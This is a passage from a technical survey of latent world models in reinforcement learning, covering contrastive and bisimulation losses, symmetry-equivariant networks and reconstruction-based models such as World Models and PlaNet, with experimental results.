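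They also used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The agent moves a picture across a 7 × 7 grid to a target position. Training and test goals lie on opposite sides of the centre, and the test also uses pictures absent from training.

The table gives the average number of steps per episode, so lower is better.

| Method | One object, training goals | One object, test goals | Two objects, test goals | New clothing, test goals |
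|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, one negative | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Auto-encoder, then transition model | 13.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 63.4 |
| Auto-encoder and transition model together | 23.5 | 21.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| No negatives | 82.9 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 64.9 |
| Model-free | 10.0 | 67.3 | 38.3 | 8.2 |

Removing the negatives has the clearest effect. It raises the average on new single-object goals from 7.5 steps to 86, and plots of the latent space show the codes shrinking together. The model-free agent does well on the goals it trained on but takes 67 steps on new ones. The contrastive method's advantage over the first auto-encoder method is less certain in the single-object task. The auto-encoder method averages 10.0 steps with a standard deviation of 5.6 across five runs, compared with 0.2 for the contrastive method, so some auto-encoder runs may have done about as well. In the clothing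 task both auto-encoder methods fail badly, which van der Pol and colleagues attribute to their focus on reconstructing individual images.

Using three or five negative samples instead of one hardly changes the results in the object tasks. The number matters more without the reward term. Removing that term lengthens episodes on new goals from 7.5 to 68.5 steps with a single negative, but they stay near 7.5 steps with three or five. Enough negatives can apparently separate the states without rewards, at least in a small room.

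CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, tests the method on continuous states. Episodes last at most 200 steps, and longer is better. With full training, the model-free agent lasts 198 steps and the contrastive method with five negatives lasts 186. With only 100 trajectories of training data, the model-free agent falls to 24 steps and the contrastive method with five negatives to 172. On the same data, the jointly trained auto-encoder reaches 155, though its results vary widely between runs, and the contrastive method with one negative reaches 127. The experiment supports the claim that planning with a learned model needs less data. It is less informative about whether the contrastive loss is the best way to learn that model, since CartPole's state is already a short list of numbers that an auto-encoder can easily reproduce.

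Projected onto a plane, the 50-dimensional latent codes of the single-object task form two grids, one for the room before the agent picks up the key and one for afterwards. The codes from the auto-encoders are less regular. A later section discusses whether such a picture makes a model interpretable.

In the clothing task, the codes for each garment also form a square grid, but the grids for different garments do not line up. A shirt and a boot at the same position behave identically and never occur in the same trajectory, so the loss would allow the encoder to give them the same code, but it learned separate ones. The agent still handles new garments well, so it can generalise without merging the states that a minimal homomorphism would merge.

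### How negatives determine what the state contains

The transition loss is a variant of one from a slightly earlier model by some of the same researchers. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, divide the latent state into K slots, one for each object. The encoder extracts an object from the image into each slot, and a graph neural network predicts how each object's code changes, taking the action and the other objects into account. For a step from z to z′ and a randomly chosen state with code z̃, the loss averages over the slots:

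d(z + T(z, a), z′) + max(0, ε − d(z̃, z′))

The loss has no reward term, so only the hinge prevents collapse. The hinge compares the codes of two observed states instead of comparing a negative with the prediction. When Kipf and colleagues put the whole loss inside the hinge, accuracy over ten steps fell from 99.9% to below 20%, probably because training could reduce that loss just by making all the codes longer.

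The main test has five objects in a 5 × 5 grid, where an object cannot move into an occupied cell. The model predicts ten steps ahead, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the code of the true outcome than to the code of any reference state. The contrastive model succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with 6.5% for an auto-encoder world model. Replacing the contrastive loss with a pixel loss reduces the score to 1.4%, and removing the division into objects reduces it to 24%. But on two Atari games, the best ten-step scores are only about 12%.

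The hinge prevents all states from sharing one code, but the encoder can still leave out most of the scene. Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021), in *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, made two of the five objects in the same grid world immovable. The ten-step score fell from 100% to 12%, and the model encoded only the two fixed objects and did not represent transitions at all.

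Their explanation is that the negatives came mostly from other episodes. The two fixed objects can occupy 25 cells in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, so their positions almost always distinguish one episode from another. They are also trivial to predict because they never move. An encoder can therefore keep both parts of the loss low by representing only the fixed objects and ignoring everything the agent can change. The loss alone would not reveal this partial collapse.

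When Biza and colleagues drew half the negatives from the same episode, the fixed objects were no longer enough to tell all the negatives apart, and the score recovered to 95%. A three-dimensional version reached 74%. If all the negatives come from the same episode, however, the encoder may omit features that stay constant throughout an episode but affect later rewards. Van der Pol and colleagues sample this way, which could matter in tasks where, for example, the colour of a room determines which object is valuable.

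The choice of negatives also affects the evaluation. On more varied Atari data, the ten-step score of the standard model rose from 9% to 42% in Pong and from 17% to 97% in Space Invaders. Biza and colleagues suspect that the test became easier, because picking the right state out of 100 takes less precision when the other 99 look very different. A high ranking score therefore shows that the model can distinguish the right state from the alternatives in the test, but the model may still miss details that all these states share.

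### Using rewards to shape the latent space

Negatives separate states whether or not the difference matters to the task. A different approach relies on rewards to keep apart the states that need separate codes. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, train an encoder φ with two losses:

L_R = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

The reward loss is the error in the predicted reward. In the transition loss, φP is the distribution of codes that results from acting and then encoding, P̄ is the model's predicted distribution, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. In a deterministic environment, W is the distance between the predicted and the actual next code.

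If L_R and L_P denote the largest errors over all state–action pairs, the model's Q-values for a policy π differ from the true ones by at most:

(L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ)

The constant K limits how steeply the policy's value in the model can change with distance in latent space. The bound applies to policies whose values are smooth enough for such a constant to exist. For an optimal policy, K can be as large as K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P limit how quickly the model's predicted rewards and transitions change between nearby codes. If K_R and K_P are both 1, the rewards are exact and L_P is 0.01, this largest K gives a bound on the value error of 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The bound therefore grows quickly with the horizon, as Ravindran and Barto's does.

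Gelada and colleagues prove a similar result for losses averaged over the states a policy visits. These averages can be measured during training, but the guarantee is weak for states the policy rarely reaches. They also show that when both losses are zero everywhere, states with nearby codes have a small bisimulation distance. The converse need not hold, so the encoder may still give equivalent states different codes.

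In practice, the encoder sometimes learns to ignore differences between identical copies of an environment. In a simulation called DonutWorld, an agent earns rewards for running clockwise around a track. In one version, the environment had four identical tracks and the agent started on one of them at random. The trained encoder almost completely ignored which track the agent was on. Using negatives from other episodes would have pushed the representations of the four tracks apart.

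Gelada and colleagues report that the encoder can still collapse early in training, when it tends to output zero for every state until the reward loss corrects it. The encoder recovered within a few thousand iterations in DonutWorld, but recovery is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari games, and they suggest adding a value or reconstruction loss. Van der Pol and colleagues tested a version without negatives that closely resembles DeepMDP. It failed, probably because rewards in those tasks are sparse.

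On Atari, Gelada and colleagues trained the encoder jointly with a model-free agent, whose own loss also discourages collapse. The added losses improved the agent's scores on nearly all 60 games. Predicting the next latent state helped more than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next image. The agent did not plan with the model, so the gains show that the losses produce useful features, but not that long rollouts are accurate.

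Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, go further and train the encoder to make distances in latent space equal to bisimulation distances. Their method, deep bisimulation for control, takes random pairs of recorded states i and j and minimises:

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

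The first term is the distance between the two codes, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The other terms give the target distance, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next states. During this update, the method holds the codes inside the target fixed and adjusts the first term to match the target. It trains the transition model and the policy in separate steps.

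This loss merges states that differ only in irrelevant ways. If two images show the same cell with the lamp on and off, their current and future rewards are the same, so the target distance between them is zero. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background and on a driving task with changing weather and light. They report that it was substantially more robust to these distractions than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive losses, which are designed to capture everything predictable in the image.

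Differences in reward also keep the codes apart. If all the recorded rewards are equal, a constant encoder makes every term of the loss zero, so the loss alone permits collapse. Zhang and colleagues also train the encoder with the agent's value loss, but this helps only once the agent has found some reward.

The distance compares the actions that the current policy takes, instead of the worst case over all actions. On the four-cell grid, an agent that goes east from A and north from B reaches G with the same reward, so the distance between A and B is zero, where the ordinary metric gives 9. But the policy chooses its action from the code, so if the encoder merged A and B, the policy could no longer go east from one and north from the other. Without the action relabelling of a full homomorphism, training on this distance pulls the codes for A and B together, while the value loss pushes them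 apart because east has different Q-values in the two cells.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) continues this approach by adding a bisimulation encoder to a world model that predicts its own future latent states. The encoder is meant to suppress visual features that don't matter for planning.

### Random transitions

Van der Pol and colleagues' theorem covers only deterministic environments, and their transition model outputs a single code. Suppose moving east from A reaches G with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. If we ignore the hinge term, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is nine-tenths of the way from A's code to G's, which doesn't represent any cell.

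The softmax can't recover the true probabilities from this point, because it is computed from distances, not from how often each outcome occurs. With τ = 0.1, the abstract MDP gives success a probability above 0.999. Raising τ to 0.3 lowers this to about 0.90, but also gives a probability of about 0.03 to B, which the agent cannot reach by this move. It also gives moves that always succeed a success probability of only 0.93.

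Randomness also changes what the encoder retains. If the lamp blinks at random, bringing the lamp-on and lamp-off codes together reduces the transition error, but the hinge penalises this whenever one serves as a negative for the other. How close the codes end up depends on how often that happens. The loss can likewise favour merging the codes for different positions of an object that moves at random, even when the object affects the reward and the agent needs to know where it is.

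Van der Pol and colleagues say that preliminary experiments on stochastic environments went well, but they give no results. Kipf and colleagues say their model is limited to fully deterministic worlds. When they made one of the five objects move at random, the ten-step score fell from 99.9% to 90.4%. The decline is mild, perhaps because the four objects the agent controls are usually enough to identify the right outcome.

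DeepMDP's theory handles random transitions, since its loss compares whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance is expensive to compute and hard to estimate without bias from samples, however, and Gelada and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by assuming deterministic transitions. Deep bisimulation for control offers one later answer. Its transition model predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, for which the distance has a simple formula:

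W₂² = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Σᵢ^½ − Σⱼ^½‖²

The model can therefore represent how uncertain an outcome is, and training can compare two uncertain outcomes without sampling. But a Gaussian has a single peak, so for the unreliable move east from A, its centre would again lie between the codes of A and G, even though the agent always ends up in one of those two cells.

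## Building symmetry groups into the latent space

With the contrastive loss, the networks must learn from data how moves in different parts of a room resemble each other. A designer who knows that the environment has a symmetry can instead build it into the model, so that it holds regardless of the training data. This also avoids a problem in the four-cell grid, where an encoder that merges the mirror-image cells A and B cannot support a policy that goes east from one and north from the other. A symmetric model gives A and B different codes, related by a fixed rule.

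### Groups and representations

Suppose the action "turn right" rotates an agent by 90 degrees, so four turns return it to its original heading. The turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A group is a set of transformations in which any two performed in a row equal a member of the set, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Here, a turn by 270 degrees undoes a turn by 90. The states reachable from a given state through the group's transformations form that state's orbit, which here consists of the four headings.

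A group representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each member g of the group, so that performing two transformations in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. If the latent state stores the heading as two numbers, with east as (1, 0) and north as (0, 1), the matrix for a right turn sends (x, y) to (y, −x). Starting from east, four right turns give (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again.

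The same group can act very differently on different data. In *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, Park, Biza and colleagues (2022) point out that quarter turns need 2 × 2 matrices in the plane but 784 × 784 matrices on a 28 × 28 image. For photographs of a car turning on the spot, it is hard to write down how the pixels change.

An agent's actions do not always form a group. On the four-cell grid, moving north from C and moving north from A both end in A, so nothing can undo "north". On a grid whose edges wrap around, every move has an inverse, which is one reason such grids are common in this research.

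### Symmetries of the problem and actions of the agent

The agent can turn right, but it has no action that reflects the whole room about its diagonal. Symmetry equivariance concerns transformations of the problem, whether or not the agent can perform them. Let g·x and g·a be the transformed observation and action. For example, the reflection turns "east" into "north". The encoder E and the transition model f must satisfy:

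E(g·x) = ρ(g) E(x)

f(ρ(g)z, g·a) = ρ(g) f(z, a)

In the same notation, action-equivariance requires E(T(x, a)) = f(E(x), a), where T is the true effect of the action. The symmetry conditions do not involve T, so a network with the right structure satisfies them before any training, when its predictions are still useless.

A model can also be action-equivariant without being symmetric. The codes from the previous section, A = (0, √2), B = (√2, 0), C = (0, 0) and G = (√2, √2), have both properties, because swapping the two coordinates has the same effect as reflecting the room. If we move A's code to (0, 5), the transition model can learn new displacements and still predict every move, but the swap no longer turns A's code into B's.

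For example, Park and colleagues use Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. The agent's actions are forces on the joints, while the symmetries are rotations and reflections of the scene. Rotating the scene leaves the forces unchanged, and reflecting it reverses their signs.

### From a symmetry to a smaller problem

Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, connect such symmetries to MDP homomorphisms. An MDP has a symmetry group if, for every g in the group:

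R(s, a) = R(g·s, g·a)

p(s′ | s, a) = p(g·s′ | g·s, g·a)

Mapping each state–action pair to one representative of its orbit then gives a homomorphism. The first condition ensures that all pairs in an orbit have the same reward, and the second ensures that they have the same probability of reaching each orbit of next states. The resulting abstract MDP is the quotient MDP, and lifting an optimal policy for it gives an optimal policy for the original MDP.

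The group for the four-cell grid contains the reflection and the transformation that changes nothing. Its orbits are {A, B}, {C} and {G}, so the quotient has the same three states as the chain in the section on homomorphisms. But the quotient has 8 state–action pairs, while the smallest abstract MDP has 6. Moving north and moving west from A both hit a wall, but no symmetry of the room relates them, so the quotient keeps them separate. It also keeps moves in G separate when no symmetry relates them.

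This compression is weaker, but the designer avoids a hard search for symmetries. Van der Pol and colleagues note that computing an MDP's symmetries exactly is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical up to relabelling, even when the dynamics are fully known. Their method needs only a symmetry that a person can recognise.

### Networks with a known symmetry

An MDP homomorphic network outputs a policy for the original problem without constructing the quotient. A lifted policy gives matched actions equal probabilities, so π(a | s) = π(g·a | g·s), and the network must have this property for any weights. It is enough for every layer to be equivariant. If the matrix L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g its output, the weight matrix W must satisfy K_g W = W L_g for all g. Averaging any matrix over the group gives one that does:

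S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ W L_g, summed over the |G| members of the group

In CartPole, a mirror reflection changes the sign of all the inputs and swaps the actions "left" and "right". Consider a single layer whose only input is the pole's angle, with random weights of 3 for "right" and 1 for "left". Swapping the weights and changing their signs gives −1 for "right" and −3 for "left". Averaging the two versions gives 1 for "right" and −1 for "left", which leaves one free weight instead of two. The score for "right" when the pole leans 0.1 to the right now equals the score for "left" when it leans 0.1 to the left.

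To build a full layer, van der Pol and colleagues average many random matrices in this way, extract a basis from the results, and train only its coefficients, so training cannot break the symmetry. Their networks learned faster than ordinary ones on CartPole, on a wrap-around grid where the agent chases prey, and on Pong. On Pong they also beat data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of its experience. The difference was much smaller on the Atari game Breakout. These experiments measured how quickly an agent learns a policy, and the networks did not predict future states.

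*Equivariant MuZero* (2023) extends the idea to an agent that plans with a latent world model. Its encoder, transition model and policy are equivariant, while its predicted rewards and values are invariant (unchanged by the symmetry). The proof that planning is also equivariant is by induction on the steps of the tree search. If the search statistics for a rotated observation are the rotated statistics for the original, the search picks the rotated branch next, and the updated statistics still correspond. The agent therefore responds to a rotated observation with the rotated action.

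### Learning how a symmetry acts

These constructions require a formula for how the symmetry changes the input. Park and colleagues' symmetric embedding networks handle images for which no simple formula exists. An unconstrained network first maps the image to features meant to transform in a known way under the symmetry. An equivariant encoder and an equivariant transition model then process these features, and all three parts train together on a contrastive loss.

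The first network isn't constrained to be equivariant, but the later parts can predict well only if its features transform in the way those parts require. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler task, finding the peaks of a wave. They put an unconstrained layer in front of two convolutional layers, which treat every position alike. After training, each column of the unconstrained layer's weights was approximately a shifted copy of the one before, so the layer had learned the shift symmetry from the task. In their world-model experiments, the approach could improve accuracy and generalisation over both fully equivariant and non-equivariant models.

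The *Homomorphism Autoencoder* (2022) makes an even weaker assumption, that actions transform the world as members of some group, without specifying which member each action corresponds to or how they combine. A network φ converts the signal for an action into a matrix, and the matrix exponential turns this into an invertible matrix ρ(a) that multiplies the latent state z. Training compares ρ(a₂)ρ(a₁)z with the encoding of what the agent observes after both actions. Matching two steps at a time pushes the matrices to combine as the actions do. A decoder must also reconstruct the observations, which prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same code. In this design, the agent's actions are the group's transformations, so the learned matrices serve as both the group representation and the transition model.

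Another line of work learns the homomorphism itself for robots and other systems with continuous actions. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) defines a continuous MDP homomorphism by a state map f and an action map gₛ for each state, as in the finite case. The probability of landing in a set of states replaces the sum over next states, and an action's effect must vary smoothly with the action. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) proves that improving the policy by gradient steps in the abstract MDP is equivalent to doing so in the original. Its algorithm learns the maps and the policy together, using Taylor and colleagues' lax bisimulation metric, and outperformed strong baselines with both state and pixel observations. Because the algorithm does not start from a particular symmetry group, it can in principle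 merge states that no obvious symmetry relates.

### A latent space with the shape of the group

Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, leave the networks unconstrained and change the space in which the codes lie. They represent a heading as an angle, a number that returns to 0 when it reaches 2π. The transition model adds a learned amount to it:

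z′ = (z + Δ(z, a)) mod 2π

If the model learns that a right turn adds π/2 to the latent angle, four right turns lead exactly back to the starting code. In an ordinary vector space, adding the same non-zero displacement four times never returns to the starting point, so the model has to learn a different displacement for each heading. On a ring of seven cells, the trained model added 2π/7 for each move, although the designers had not specified the number of cells.

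Most environments also contain features that aren't cyclic. In a small grid world where the agent can turn or move forward, Delliaux and colleagues represent its heading as one angle and its position as two ordinary numbers. The designer specifies which coordinates each action leaves unchanged, so that turning cannot alter the position.

The hardest test uses first-person images from VizDoom, a 3D video game, with turns of 36 degrees and a latent state of only three numbers. The score is the percentage of held-out transitions for which the true next state is the closest match to the model's prediction.

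| Model | Score on VizDoom |
|---|---|
| Angle plus two ordinary coordinates | 81.0 |
| Three ordinary coordinates | 59.3 |
| Contrastive method from the previous section | 42.4 |
| Rotation matrices, with no unstructured part | 17.6 |

The rotation-matrix model got a perfect score on a 5 × 5 wrap-around grid, where everything is cyclic. Its failure on VizDoom therefore suggests that the unstructured coordinates matter a great deal. The method assumes deterministic transitions and exact symmetries, and the designer must know the kind of group in advance.

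### Encouraging regular effects without a group

Some models only encourage actions to have similar effects everywhere. In the four-cell grid's code, moving east adds (√2, 0) in A and C but nothing in B and G, where the agent hits a wall. The simple rule that east always adds the same vector is therefore sometimes wrong. In *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024) penalise the mutual information between the latent state and the change an action produces. This mutual information measures how much knowing the state helps to predict the change. The model can still learn a different effect at the wall if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. They report better prediction, generalisation and performance on later tasks. *Learning Parsimonious Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes all transitions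 with a small set of learned matrices. Its model could plan after observing fewer transitions, though mostly in simple environments that such a set describes well.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, obtain regular action effects without explicitly requiring them. Their model has to predict the next latent state and infer the action from the latent states before and after it. Inferring the action prevents complete collapse, because a constant encoder would give no information about the action.

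In the simplest test by Ivashkov and colleagues, the agent moves a dot around an image. The latent state has 64 dimensions, but two of them carry almost all the variation, and each action shifts the latent state by nearly the same vector wherever the dot is. No term in the loss requires this. They suggest that a consistent shift is an easy way to make the action recoverable. On Reacher, whose state consists of two joint angles, the latent states formed circles, the shape that Delliaux and colleagues impose.

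They also prove that exact action-equivariance makes latent transitions combine as the actions do. Let f be the encoder and g_a the transition model for action a. Starting from the code f(o) of an observation o, the argument takes two steps:

g_b(g_a(f(o))) = g_b(f(a(o))) = f(b(a(o)))

Predicting the effect of action a and then of action b therefore gives the code of the true outcome of taking both. If the actions form a group, the transitions inherit its structure on the codes of real observations, even if the designer doesn't specify the group.

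In a simulated task of moving a cube with a robot gripper, planning with this model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for an otherwise similar model that prevents collapse by pushing the codes towards a Gaussian distribution. The two models performed about equally on three two-dimensional tasks. The inverse loss tends to make the encoder drop whatever the agent cannot control. In one test, the encoder left out a second dot that moved at random, which would be a problem if the agent had to avoid that dot.

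### How much data a symmetry saves

In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the number of episodes in which a learning agent does noticeably worse than the optimum. A standard upper bound is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the largest number of possible next states. Learning in the quotient MDP divides each of these by the size of its orbits. On a ring of N cells with N rotations, only the number of states shrinks, so the bound falls by a factor of N. They also prove a lower bound that falls as the orbits of states and actions get larger, and they extend the upper bound to continuous spaces.

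The division is exact only if all orbits are the same size. On the four-cell grid, C and G lie on the mirror line, so a two-member group reduces four states to three rather than two.

Mazouz and colleagues tested the ring with ten random seeds per size. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent converged.

| Cells in the ring | Ordinary | Equivariant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
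| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

The advantage grows with the number of cells in the ring, N, as the theory predicts, but not in proportion to it. The advantage is well below N for rings of up to 35 cells and about twice N at 40 cells. The sudden rise at 40 looks more like a breakdown of the ordinary learner than a confirmation of the formula.

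On a 5 × 5 Rubik's cube, an MDP homomorphic network solved 81% of the puzzles, compared with 43% for an ordinary network. Converting each cube to a standard orientation before giving it to an ordinary network worked just as well, at 84%. The gain on this task therefore comes from using the symmetry and does not require a special architecture.

### What exact equivariance guarantees

The preprint by Wang (2026), *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, asks what happens when a world model trains on a narrow range of orientations and then faces the rest. Write F(x, a) for the predicted next code, f(E(x), a). If the encoder and transition model are equivariant and ρ(g) is a rotation, which preserves lengths, then:

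‖F(g·x, g·a) − E(g·x′)‖ = ‖ρ(g)(F(x, a) − E(x′))‖ = ‖F(x, a) − E(x′)‖

The prediction error is therefore the same in every orientation, including those absent from training. This holds for any weights, so it remains true throughout training. It also holds for rollouts of any length, because a chain of equivariant steps is itself equivariant.

Wang compared such models with larger ordinary networks. The ratio below divides the error in unseen orientations by the error in familiar ones.

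| Data | Equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block in a 2D simulation | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| 3D point clouds | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Recorded movements of a real robot arm | 1.000 | 11.4 |

A ratio of 1 follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct. It doesn't mean that the error is small. In the 3D experiments, the equivariant model's squared error was about 23% to 43% of the error from predicting no change, and its accuracy in familiar orientations was no better than the ordinary network's. The ordinary networks had also not trained on rotated copies of the data. When Wang added copies covering the whole group, their ratios fell to between 1.06 and 1.46.

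The experiments ran on a laptop. The robot test used 40 recorded episodes that Wang rotated in software. The rotated data have the symmetry by construction, so the test does not show that a physical robot would behave the same way in a new orientation.

A planner can break the symmetry even if the model preserves it. In the block-pushing task, Wang paired each of 48 problems with rotated versions. With an equivariant planner, the final error in the block's angle was the same for the original and rotated versions. With an ordinary planner, which limited each component of the action separately, the errors differed by up to 34 degrees on individual problems, although the average difference was close to zero.

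### When the symmetry breaks

The main objection to all these methods is that real tasks rarely have the symmetries designers assume. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, list uneven dynamics, limits on a robot's motors and reward design among the causes. The symmetry often fails in only a few places, but Bellman updates to an agent's value estimates can spread the resulting errors to every state.

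Suppose a wall now separates A from G on the four-cell grid, but the state still records only the agent's position. An equivariant policy must choose east from A as often as it chooses north from B. If it always takes the direct route from B, an agent starting in A walks into the wall forever. With γ = 0.9, that gives A a value of −10, compared with −2.71 for the detour through C and B. Choosing at random between the two directions helps the agent in A but slows it down in B.

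The wall breaks the symmetry because the state leaves it out. If the agent saw an image that included the wall, reflecting the image would move the wall too, and the symmetry would still hold. Adding information to the observation can therefore fix some failures, but it doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong transformation, such as one that turns a scene on its side without changing the direction of gravity.

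Chang and colleagues bound the damage by comparing the true MDP with one that averages rewards and transitions over the group. Let ε_R be the error in the reward for a state–action pair, ε_P the amount of probability on the wrong next states, and V_max the largest possible size of a value. The optimal Q-values of the two MDPs differ by at most:

max (ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Like Ravindran and Barto's bound, this bound can far exceed the actual error. On the earlier version of the grid with unequal success rates, merging A and B did not make the agent perform any worse, so a slight asymmetry everywhere can do less harm than one wall.

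One response is approximate equivariance, which relaxes the constraint throughout the network so that the data can override it. Chang and colleagues object that this loses some of the data efficiency even where the symmetry is exact. They instead propose a gate that chooses, for each state and action, between an equivariant value network and an ordinary one. To train the gate, they fit two models that predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. On the grid with the wall, the equivariant model has to make matching predictions for east from A and north from B, although only the second move succeeds. The unconstrained model can learn both outcomes, so the two models disagree strongly there, and the gate learns to use the ordinary network.

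If the gate finds every broken pair, the bound on the value error falls to zero. In grid-world, locomotion and manipulation experiments that used state variables rather than images, the method outperformed both strictly and approximately equivariant agents. The gate depends on the unconstrained model, whose disagreement is informative only after it has had enough experience near the wall, so the agent's data savings are smallest where the symmetry fails.

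Building in an imperfect symmetry can still be better than extrapolating without one. When Wang deliberately distorted the 3D environment, the equivariant model's error in unseen orientations rose but stayed below the ordinary network's, even when more than half the symmetry was gone. However, an equivariant model's errors can be misleading. A single-output equivariant model trained equally on both moves in the walled grid would minimise its squared error by predicting that moving east from A leads halfway to G, so a person reading its rollouts would not see the wall in A or the clear path from B.

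## World models trained to reconstruct observations

Some world models keep enough information in the latent state to reconstruct what the agent sees. During training, a decoder turns the latent state back into an image, and the loss penalises the difference between this image and the real one. These models require no prior knowledge of the environment's structure, unlike the symmetric models in the previous section.

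### The case for reconstruction

A world model can learn to reconstruct observations from recordings without rewards, before anyone has chosen a task. If the decoder can reproduce an image exactly, the latent state contains everything in the image, including whatever a future reward might depend on, so an agent can use the same model for many tasks.

Images also provide much more feedback than rewards. A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, so every step gives the model thousands of errors to correct. A reward is one number, and in many tasks it is usually zero.

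The decoder discourages collapse without negatives. Suppose the agent sees the four-cell grid as an image of four pixels, with a 1 in its own cell and 0 in the others. If the encoder gives all four cells the same code, the decoder must output the same image every time. When the agent visits the cells equally often, the best such image has ¼ in every pixel, with a squared error of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. If the code instead identifies the agent's cell, the decoder can reduce the error to zero.

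The decoder can also turn predicted latent states into images, so an engineer can watch a rollout as a video and look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage of models that predict pixels.

### Training a policy inside a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three parts, trained one after another. The first is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses each frame into a code of 32 or 64 numbers and whose decoder reconstructs the frame from that code. Its training also keeps the codes close to a Gaussian distribution. The second is a recurrent network that predicts the next code from the current code, the action and its own memory. The third is a small controller that chooses actions from the code and the recurrent network's memory, and it is the only part that learns from rewards.

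In a car-racing game, the controller had 867 parameters. It scored 632 on average when it received only the code and 906 when it also received the recurrent network's memory; a score of 900 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to information in the memory about what is likely to happen next.

They then trained a controller entirely inside the model of a second game, a VizDoom scenario in which the agent must dodge fireballs. The recurrent network predicts the next code as a mixture of five Gaussians, so it can represent "the monster fires" and "the monster waits" as separate possibilities. A temperature setting controls how randomly it samples outcomes. The table shows the average number of steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100. An average above 750 in the real game counts as success.

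| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model never samples the outcome in which a monster fires, so the agent survives almost to the end inside the model but does no better than a random policy in the real game. In early experiments, the controller also found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed inside the model. A higher temperature adds randomness, which makes such flaws harder to exploit, but too much makes the game too hard to learn.

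### The recurrent state-space model

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this encoder memoryless because it processes each frame without using the recurrent network's state. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) connected the two parts in an agent called PlaNet. PlaNet's recurrent state-space model became the basis of the first three Dreamer agents.

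The latent state has two parts, a deterministic memory hₜ and a stochastic code zₜ. At each step, the model does the following:

1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It predicts a distribution over the new code from the memory alone. This distribution, p(zₜ | hₜ), is the prior.
3. When the new image xₜ arrives, the encoder uses both the image and the memory to produce a second distribution, the posterior q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
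4. It samples a code and uses it, together with the memory, to predict the reward and redraw the image.

While the agent is acting in the environment, the code comes from the posterior. In a rollout it comes from the prior.

For example, moving east from A on the four-cell grid reaches G with probability 0.9. The memory records that the agent was in A and tried to move east. The prior should favour the code for G but leave some probability for A, and the posterior should identify the actual outcome from the image. PlaNet's codes are Gaussian, so they are poorly suited to an outcome that must be one of two cells. DreamerV2 (2020) switched to discrete codes, which can give each outcome its own probability.

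In PlaNet's experiments, removing either the memory or the stochastic code from the latent state hurt performance, and the agent did not learn at all without the stochastic code. The memory carries information about earlier events forward without passing it through a random sampling step each time. The stochastic code lets the model predict more than one possible future, which makes it harder for a planner to exploit the model's errors.

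PlaNet searches for each action because it has no policy network. It samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and concentrates its next samples around the best 100. After ten rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan. One decision therefore requires 120,000 predicted steps. The search is faster because it never uses the decoder, and *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) identifies this speed as PlaNet's main advantage.

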